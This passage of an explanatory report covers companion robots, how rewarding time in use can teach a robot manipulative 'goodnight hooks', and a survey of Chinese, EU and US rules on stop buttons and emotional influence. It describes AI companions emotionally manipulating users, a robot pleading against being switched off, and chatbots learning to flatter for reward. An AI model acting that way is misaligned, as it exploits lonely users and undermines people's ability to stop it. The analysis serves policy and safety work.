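Some companies now sell robots whose main function is emotional attachment. In June 2026, the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid for "emotional companionship", starting at 119,800 yuan ($17,622). China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,000 pre-orders by early July. UBTech insists that the robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", and two industry bodies have called for ethical limits on such products. UBTech also claims that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. If that is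 true, the robot could detect when its owner is too sad to talk about money, but also when he is sad enough to buy something.

### How a robot can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the clingy replies came from developers' instructions or from how the models learned. A model could learn to reply this way even if nobody at the company wants to manipulate anyone.

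Suppose a home robot can give two replies to "goodnight", and its software scores each reply by how long the person keeps talking. The times below come from the experiment with Jessie.

| Reply to "goodnight" | Further use |
|---|---|
| "Goodnight, sleep well." | 0.27 minutes |
| "Goodnight. Before you go, there's something I want to tell you." | 1.63 minutes |

At first the robot uses the second reply, the hook, only once in 100 goodnights. Every week the software adjusts the mix. It multiplies each reply's share by its score and rescales the two shares so that they add up to 100%. Because the hook scores about six times as high, the odds of the robot using it grow about sixfold each week:

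| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of goodnights with the hook | 1% | 6% | 27% | 70% | 93% |

After a month, when someone is about to go to bed, the robot almost always says something to keep them talking. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to hold people back, and the software has no concept of loneliness or curiosity. The engineers may see only a chart of rising use. A real system chooses among far more replies and learns less neatly, but it also learns to favour whatever raises its score.

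How often the software uses the hook depends on how it scores replies. If it counted only the minutes before "goodnight", both replies would score the same and the hook would stay at 1%. Scoring by enjoyment would also remove the hook's advantage. In the follow-up experiment, after a 15-minute chat, people who got the "one more thing" reply enjoyed the prospect of chatting on about as much as those who got a neutral farewell (57 and 58 points out of 100). But to eliminate the hook, the software would have to subtract minutes after a goodbye from the score.

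Optimising for attachment can go wrong in the same way. If the score rises when the father says he missed the robot, the software may produce more replies that make him miss it, including ones that discourage him from ringing a friend. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on a related problem in chatbots, which learn to flatter people because training rewards the answers people prefer.

This doesn't excuse the company. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that developers and sellers share responsibility for a harmful deception, even an unintended one, if they should have foreseen it. Experiments have now shown what keeps people talking, so a company that rewards its software for minutes of use can foresee the result.

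### Four design rules

The first rule is that a robot never appeals against being switched off. This rules out the plea about the dark, and it should also cover gestures, since a robot could otherwise droop its head instead of pleading. A robot that is already stopping can still give safety information, such as the warning about the hob. The rule doesn't cover how robots influence people about pills or subscriptions.

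Banning optimisation for attachment or time in use would deal with the goodnight hook, and with the sad look if the robot learned it because it worked. Such a ban is hard to check because outsiders can't see what the software maximises, and a company can call its target "satisfaction". But outsiders can repeat the audit by saying goodbye to the robot 200 times and counting the hooks. If they find none, as with Flourish, they can be 95% confident that the robot uses hooks in fewer than about 1.5% of such goodbyes. The test would miss a robot that tries to keep people from leaving only after months with them, so auditors also need access to the training targets.

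The robot could be required to tell the father that its maker earns money if he accepts the subscription. This would help, and for many adults it would be enough, but he may forget it within a minute or trust the robot anyway. Sharkey and Sharkey have similar doubts about roboticist Matthias Scheutz's proposal that robots constantly remind people they are only machines. They don't expect this to prevent attachment, and it could spoil the comfort that a patient gets from a robot pet. They suggest a law against companion robots using people's data to manipulate their purchases. For someone who depends on the robot, it would be simpler to ban sales talk altogether and have the company e-mail its offers to the daughter, who might still buy too much, but without the robot's influence.

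Easy exit means that a person can end a conversation, a session or a subscription as easily as they began it. When someone says goodbye, the robot says goodbye back and leaves anything that isn't urgent until the next day. This rule is the easiest of the four to enforce because it prohibits tactics that keep people from leaving, even if nobody can prove how the robot learned them. It also applies when a small child puts the robot away, in which case the robot should go still.

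None of these rules covers the coaxing voice, and that seems right as long as the patient has agreed to reminders and can refuse them. They would need another rule for when he refuses. The robot could remind him once more in the same tone and then tell the carer, if he has agreed to that. It shouldn't sound sadder each time he refuses.

### Warmth for lonely people and patients

The rules might make robots colder, and some people badly need warmth. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In a small randomised trial by Robinson and colleagues (2013), care-home residents who spent time with Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound, became less lonely than a comparison group. Someone who has no visitors may reasonably prefer an illusion of company to none, and may find it patronising to be protected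 from that illusion.

The evidence of harm is weaker. Sharkey and Sharkey fear that children who spend too much time with an always agreeable robot will miss out on the give and take of friendship, and that relatives will visit an old person less if a robot seems to meet their needs. They admit that the risks to children are speculative, because raising a child among robots to test them would be unethical. Their indirect evidence comes from neglected children in Romanian orphanages and infant monkeys with artificial mothers. Both groups had almost no care, which is very different from spending an hour a day with a toy. There is better evidence that losing an artificial companion hurts people. When the app Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief.

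A larger trial makes the choice between warmth and honesty less stark. Moyle and colleagues (2017) compared Paro, a robotic seal, with ordinary care and with the same seal switched off, among 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than ordinary care did. Its only clear advantage over the switched-off seal was that people looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the comfort may therefore come from holding something soft and from the attention that comes with it, rather than from the seal seeming to have feelings.

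The rules would also allow most of a robot's warmth. A robot can listen, remember a grandchild's name and speak kindly without begging to stay on or selling anything. Rewarding attachment is the harder case, because a robot seal like Paro is meant to be lovable. Its makers can still judge it by whether patients are calmer and less lonely, including on days without it, rather than by how much they miss it. If a patient becomes distressed whenever a carer takes the seal away, that should count against the design, even though it would score well on a measure of attachment.

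Sharkey and Sharkey would put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as with medicines. They would keep robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people off the market until there was convincing evidence that the robots did more good than harm. This would delay some useful products, and a small company might not be able to afford the trials. The requirement still seems reasonable for a robot meant to be a child's main companion, but excessive for a talking vacuum cleaner.

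A single sentence can determine whether a robot comforts or manipulates a lonely man at bedtime. If it answers "Goodnight. I'm here if you can't sleep," it offers him company and leaves him free to go. He may well stay up talking to it for another hour, but that is his choice as long as nothing rewards the robot for the extra time.

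## What laws, standards and official guidelines require

A law binds the people it covers, and an authority or a court can penalise them for breaking it. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, but China also issues mandatory national standards, and nobody there may make, import or sell a product that doesn't meet them. A guideline sets out what a ministry expects of developers, often without any penalty. If a robot delays a lonely man at bedtime, that could break a Chinese law now in force, but it probably wouldn't break any law in most American states.

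### China's rules on emotional attachment

China's strictest rules on attachment apply to AI services in general, including chatbots. Five authorities published the Interim Measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, as Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reports. They bind companies that offer the public in mainland China an AI that imitates a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the duties article by article:

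- Manipulation: a provider may not pander to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm them.
- Disclosure: users must know that they are dealing with an AI. If someone shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them of this and show how long they have been using the service after every two hours without a break.
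- Leaving: users must have an easy way out, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. The provider must then stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction.
- Children: nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind.
- Closure: a company that ends the service must announce it in advance where possible.

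The rule on leaving fits the reply "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" almost exactly, but the reply breaks the rule only if "goodnight" counts as a request to leave. A company could claim that only its own keyword counts.

The Measures cover text, audio, video and other formats, so they don't obviously exclude an AI in a robot. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, expect some products, such as a care robot with a lifelike face, to fall under several sets of rules at once. They doubt that a body necessarily makes an AI more seductive, since a voice alone leaves more to the imagination. In their view, the body adds physical danger and a camera that is always in the room.

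UBTech's companion humanoid, the U1, would therefore probably be covered, while a robot that only carries linen would not. Teaching services are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, so a reading robot might lose the exemption if it started telling children it had missed them.

The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, pays 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, less than the price of one U1. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm. The authorities' power to suspend new registrations or shut down the service is a much stronger deterrent. The Measures don't require a robot to stop moving, so a humanoid could end the conversation as required and keep walking.

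### The Chinese guidelines for intelligent robots

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. According to Global Times, the guidelines require robots to remain under human supervision at all times. Developers must provide ways to pause, adjust or terminate a robot and to hand control to a person. Each robot must also carry a conspicuous mark identifying it as a robot.

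Developers of companion robots must assess how attached people may become and how hard they may find it to leave, and must build in a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. A company would breach this rule if it scored its robot's replies by how many more minutes people went on using the robot. The rule matches the ban on optimising for attachment proposed above.

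IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that China's ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots call for closer human supervision of more autonomous robots. Companies that develop a robot together must settle who is responsible for what. Developers must reassess the risks after a major update, a new function or a move to a new setting.

El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides* describes the guidelines as recommendations, and none of these accounts mentions a penalty. The guidelines may still gain some force through ethics reviews, because reviewers could hold a project to them. Chinese organisations have had to put ethically risky AI projects through such a review since spring 2026, and 段 and colleagues think companion robots could also need a second review by outside experts because the robots affect people's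 emotions.

The word "humans" is the weak point because it could mean the operator, the owner or anyone in the room. A manufacturer could give the stop control only to account holders and still claim to comply. China's September 2021 ethics norms for AI were just as general in giving people the right to halt an AI system at any time.

### The plan for a mandatory humanoid standard

Two days after the guidelines appeared, China's industry ministry proposed writing a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Manufacturers have nothing to comply with yet. The public had until 9 December to comment on this and eight other planned standards. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that drafting should take 18 months, so it could last until about June 2028. Manufacturers normally get time to adapt after that.

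According to Global Times, the ministry wants the standard to require a humanoid to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. The standard would also limit emotional companionship and give every robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier.

The identifier could have helped the police in Macau and Cologne to find the robots' owners, if people nearby could read it. The other requirements need much more detail:

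- A robot that runs on a language model may not have a separate emotional mode. Turning "it" off could mean a flat voice, no talk of feelings, or no memory of past conversations.
- The drafters have to decide when companionship becomes excessive. Two hours a day may be too much for a child and a comfort to a widower.
- A man whom the robot lifts out of bed every morning could confirm each lift or agree once for all of them. Someone else may have to decide for him if he no longer understands the question.

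The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the standard, along with public bodies and universities. The companies know what is technically possible, but UBTech also sells the U1 for the purpose the standard would restrict.

Physical stopping probably belongs in the standard on mechanical safety, one of the other eight. The published summaries don't describe what it would require.

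### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and organisations that use them. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain practices, including two that matter for home robots: using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

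Under either ban, an authority must also show that the system materially distorted someone's behaviour, or was meant to, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. For manipulative techniques, it must also show that they appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Because a distorting effect is enough, even without intent, a company can't escape the bans just by showing that the robot learned the behaviour by itself. It could still argue that the techniques weren't "purposefully" manipulative.

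The goodnight hook would probably be legal under this test, because an extra minute or two of conversation is not significant harm. Nao's plea about the dark was deceptive, but it would be legally relevant only if it was likely to make people leave a dangerous robot running. The clearest violation would be a robot that exploits the father's dementia to sell him one subscription after another until he can't pay his rent.

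China's Measures are easier to breach because they prohibit providers from causing dependence even if nobody loses money. A breach of the European ban is harder to prove, but the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than a thousand times the largest Chinese fine.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required suppliers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a humanoid robot in a kitchen. Article 50 does not require a warning that a person is watching through the robot's cameras, which would be more useful at home. European data protection law requires a company to tell people when it processes images of them, but the company may put this information in a privacy notice that a visitor, such as a plumber, never sees.

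### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The article gives this ability to the people an organisation assigns to oversee the system. A hospital must assign people with the necessary training and authority. The article doesn't give a patient in the corridor the right to stop the robot. A family has no duty to assign anyone, because the Act's duties for users don't apply to personal, non-professional use. The manufacturer would still have to supply the button if the robot's system counted as high-risk.

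Companies don't yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Home robots aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so a humanoid would have to qualify as a product. Under the original Act, its AI would be high-risk if the AI was a safety component or the product itself, and if a product law, such as the one on machinery, required an outside body to assess it. In May 2026, the negotiators announced that they would remove machinery from the Act's direct reach and let the European Commission add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. Article 14 may therefore never apply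 directly to an ordinary home humanoid, though it could still apply to a robot that also counts as a medical device.

### The Machinery Regulation and the household appliance exception

The Machinery Regulation, number 2023/1230, has more to offer someone standing next to a robot. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006, and binds manufacturers, importers and distributors. Its safety requirements include the following:

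- The machine has a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stopping takes priority over starting.
- It has an emergency stop, unless one would not reduce the risk. The control must be visible and quick to reach, and must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks.
- As under the standards for stopping, only a deliberate act restarts the machine after an emergency stop. An automatic machine may restart by itself after other stops if this is not dangerous.
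- Someone who supervises an autonomous mobile machine from a distance may restart it only while they can see the area where it moves, directly or by camera.

Cutting the power in an emergency could make a 60 kg robot fall on a child. That is an additional risk, so an ordinary power cut would not satisfy the second requirement. The Regulation normally requires power to the motors to be cut after a stop, but they can stay powered if the machine's operation requires it and the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. A humanoid could therefore stand still with its legs powered after an ordinary stop.

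A machine that learns must not act outside its defined task and area of movement. It must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is about to do. Designers must also consider the psychological stress of dealing with the machine, but this requirement falls far short of a ban on manipulation.

However, the Regulation may not cover a home humanoid at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. This excludes a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi. It could also exclude a humanoid that its manufacturer advertises for laundry, dishes and cleaning, since that robot does housework and has Wi-Fi too.

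| Robot | EU law most likely to govern its physical safety |
|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi | radio equipment law |
| Humanoid for housework | Machinery Regulation or radio equipment law, open to dispute |
| Humanoid that moves patients in a hospital | Machinery Regulation, and medical device law if it has a medical purpose |
| Talking toy | toy safety law |

The Machinery Regulation seems the better fit for the housework humanoid. A humanoid can fall on people, grip someone's wrist and carry boiling water through a room, and the rules on moving machines deal with such hazards. The exception makes sense for a washing machine, which stays in one place and does one job. But a manufacturer could reasonably argue that the exception also covers the humanoid, and the Commission could settle the question with a paragraph of guidance.

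If the Regulation does apply, an outside body must assess the robot when a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function. A network that detects a child and triggers the stop would probably qualify, but a conventional laser scanner doing the same job would not. It is less clear whether the balance controller qualifies. It keeps the robot upright during a stop, which looks like a safety function, but the manufacturer could argue that a network stops evolving when its training ends. Ding and colleagues found that nobody knows how often such a controller fails, which would also be a problem for an assessor.

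The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products where other laws leave gaps. Since 13 December 2024, it has allowed authorities to order dangerous products off the market, but it has no specific rule about stop buttons.

### What American authorities can do

No federal law in the United States specifically requires a home humanoid to have a stop button. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees most household goods, can order a recall if a product poses a substantial hazard, and companies must report such hazards to it promptly. It can also write a mandatory standard, but only where a voluntary one would be inadequate. It does not approve robots before they go on sale, so it usually uses its strongest powers after something has gone wrong.

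Ingold points out that the Commission's rules are written for products that change little after they leave the factory. The Commission has acknowledged in its own reporting that products with AI can keep learning in people's homes, which makes testing before sale a weak guarantee.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. If a robot told its owner that nobody could see her kitchen while a company employee was watching, the company would be an obvious target, because the statement is false and concerns something that matters to her. Emotional pressure is harder to punish as unfair, because the Commission would have to show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

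The US Federal Trade Commission's children's privacy rule requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data from a child under 13. In September 2025, the commission acted against the toy-robot maker Apitor over the collection of children's location data. A robot with an always-on camera poses a further problem because it can't reliably tell every child's face from an adult's, a problem Ingold considers close to absurd.

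States have gone further in regulating AI companions. Since November 2025, New York has required providers of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to respond safely to signs of suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the chatbot is AI where a user might be misled. The law covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A humanoid robot that chats with its owner every evening could qualify, but a simple voice-controlled speaker does not. People harmed by a violation can sue.

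Illinois's biometric law is the most expensive for a company whose robot scans guests' faces without their written consent. Damages are $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. If a robot scanned 20 people at a party this way, and a court counted one violation per person, the company would owe $20,000 to $100,000.

These state laws could be short-lived, because President Trump's Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The Senate, however, rejected a ten-year ban on such laws.

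### A proposal for four tiers of robots

Ingold proposes addressing this patchwork by attaching legal duties to the four kinds of machine he distinguishes. Smart speakers are in the lowest tier, and humanoids in care settings are in the highest.

A manufacturer that met the safety rules for its tier would be liable for an injury only if it had been negligent, while one that ignored them would be liable regardless of fault. Companies would have to report injuries, near misses, privacy violations and unexpected behaviour. For software updates, Ingold borrows a method from the US medical device regulator, which can approve certain types of change in advance so that the manufacturer needn't apply again for each one. A lead agency, or a new "National Robotics Safety Board", would be accountable for the whole system.

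The plan for updates is the most useful part because existing American consumer law is weakest on updates. The liability rule would also reward companies for complying, but it would give less to people hurt by a compliant manufacturer's robot. By contrast, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets injured people claim for defects without proving negligence.

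Sorting robots by physical ability has two drawbacks. A talking robot that sits on a shelf would be in the lowest tier, even though much of the evidence on emotional pressure comes from chat apps and a small robot that sat or stood still. An owner can also move a robot up a tier by giving it a new task, without telling anyone. If a daughter leases a humanoid to do the laundry and then asks it to help her father out of bed, it has become a care robot.

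The tiers would also need rules on who may stop and restart a robot, but Ingold proposes none. He concedes that some boundaries would seem arbitrary and that the present administration is unlikely to adopt new federal rules soon.

### Whether the standard for personal care robots is finished

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots that help people outside industry, including servant robots, devices that support someone's movement and robots that carry people. Compliance is voluntary. Companies that follow the standard must identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and meet requirements for protective and emergency stops.

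Sources disagree about when ISO 13482 was last updated. Ingold wrote in March 2026 that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had updated it in 2025. But IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview published on 19 May, describes the standard as 12 years old, with a revision still moving into final approval. The interview is the better source because it is later and more specific, so the 2014 edition was still current in May. Ingold may have been thinking of a draft, or of ISO 10218 for industrial robots, which got a new edition in 2025. A buyer who sees "ISO 13482" in a brochure should ask which edition the manufacturer means.

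In the interview, Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, complains that the revision names the hard problems without setting limits, test methods or means of enforcement for them. His main concern is hazards that arise from how a person and a robot react to each other. For example, an old man may step back and stumble because the robot has turned towards him, and the robot then has to react to his stumble. A test that measures only the robot's speed and force would not detect this kind of hazard.

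Lee argues that manufacturers can't solve the problem by limiting the robot to tidy rooms and healthy adults, because a robot that is safe only under those conditions isn't really a home robot. Setting a safe distance also requires deciding whose walk counts as normal. Older people are often the intended users, but he finds that the working groups don't systematically include them.

The criticism is right about interaction but too broad if applied to every hazard. Lee himself mentions that the standard specifies impact limits, and in 2020 ISO published a technical report with test methods for use with the 2014 edition. That report is only guidance, which supports his point that difficult matters end up in non-binding documents. But the lack of enforcement is hardly the committee's fault, since ISO can't fine anyone and a legislature would have to make the standard compulsory.

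Test methods for interaction are at least partly feasible. A laboratory could have people of different ages, some with walking frames and all wearing harnesses, pass the robot in a narrow hall and measure how often they lose their balance. It would be harder to agree on how many stumbles are acceptable.

### Other standards and earlier codes

ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in industrial workplaces, so even the finished standard would not give manufacturers requirements for robots around toddlers. Ingold calls it the first international safety standard for two-legged robots. It was still in preparation when Ding and colleagues found no standard for how an industrial humanoid should stop.

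BS 8611, a voluntary British standard first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, treats deception, over-dependence and loss of privacy as "ethical hazards". Designers assess them in the same way as physical hazards such as a sharp edge or a hot surface. The procedure is familiar to engineers, but how much dependence is tolerable remains a matter of judgement.

IEEE 7001, published in 2022, is easier to test. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one level, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something and get an immediate answer. At the next, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. A family could try out both in a shop. The standard does not require the robot to be safe, so a robot that explains its actions clearly could still do something dangerous.

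The concerns behind these documents predate today's humanoid robots. In 2010, a workshop of British researchers convened by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) drew up five principles of robotics. One was that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that it should be clear that a robot is a machine. Others made people, not robots, the responsible agents and required that someone be legally responsible for each robot. None dealt specifically with switching a robot off.

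In *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014), Riek and Howard called for respect for people's emotional needs and, as far as reasonable design objectives allowed, obvious "kill switches" and status indicators. They cited the EPSRC's rule that users should always be able to "lift the curtain" when a hidden person is operating a robot, which would suit a remote session with NEO. Ten years before Moxie's closure, they also wanted researchers to plan in advance for what happens to patients who lose a robot when a study ends.

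Riek and Howard wrote their code for a profession that had no power to enforce it. China's measures and guidelines now contain official versions of several of the code's ideas. The kill switch is now in law too, but in the EU the requirement is part of machinery rules that may not apply to robots in homes.

### The instruments compared

None of these laws, standards or guidelines requires a robot to obey every instruction or lists the instructions a home robot must refuse. The nearest rules are the EU's limits on what a learning machine may do and China's requirement that a person confirm decisions at set points. The manufacturer decides how a robot should respond to requests such as a boy asking for the bread knife.

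AI rules also leave a gap on restarting robots, as Perez found when he surveyed them. The Machinery Regulation covers restarting better, but it doesn't settle whether the owner, the resident or the person who pressed the stop button should restart the robot.

| Instrument | Must there be a stop? | Who may use it? | Who may restart? | Is emotional influence limited? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
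| China: measures on human-like AI, in force | for the conversation only | the user | not specified | yes | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
| China: guidelines for intelligent robots, recommendations | yes | "humans" | not specified | yes, including as an optimisation goal | no penalty reported |
| China: humanoid ethics standard, planned | for the emotional mode | the user | not yet known | yes | Chinese authorities, once in force |
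| EU: AI Act, bans in force, stop duty from December 2027 or August 2028 | for high-risk systems | people assigned to oversight | not specified | yes, if significant harm is likely | mainly national authorities |
| EU: Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | yes, with narrow exceptions | not restricted | anyone acting deliberately; a remote supervisor needs a view of the area | only psychological stress | national authorities |
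| US: federal consumer and trade law, in force | no specific rule | not specified | not specified | only if deceptive or unfair | Consumer Product Safety Commission, Federal Trade Commission |
| California and New York: companion laws, in force | no | not specified | not specified | partly, through disclosure and crisis rules | users in court in California, the attorney general in New York |
| ISO 13482 (2014), voluntary | yes | not specified by role | not specified by role | no specific limits | nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it |
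| ISO 25785-1, in preparation | not yet settled | not yet settled | not yet settled | outside its purpose | nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| BS 8611, voluntary | no specific rule | not specified | not specified | as a hazard to assess | nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| IEEE 7001, voluntary | no | not specified | not specified | no, only transparency | nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it |
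| EPSRC principles, historical | no | not specified | not specified | yes, for vulnerable users | nobody |
| Riek and Howard's code, historical | yes, where reasonable | not specified | not specified | yes, in general terms | nobody |
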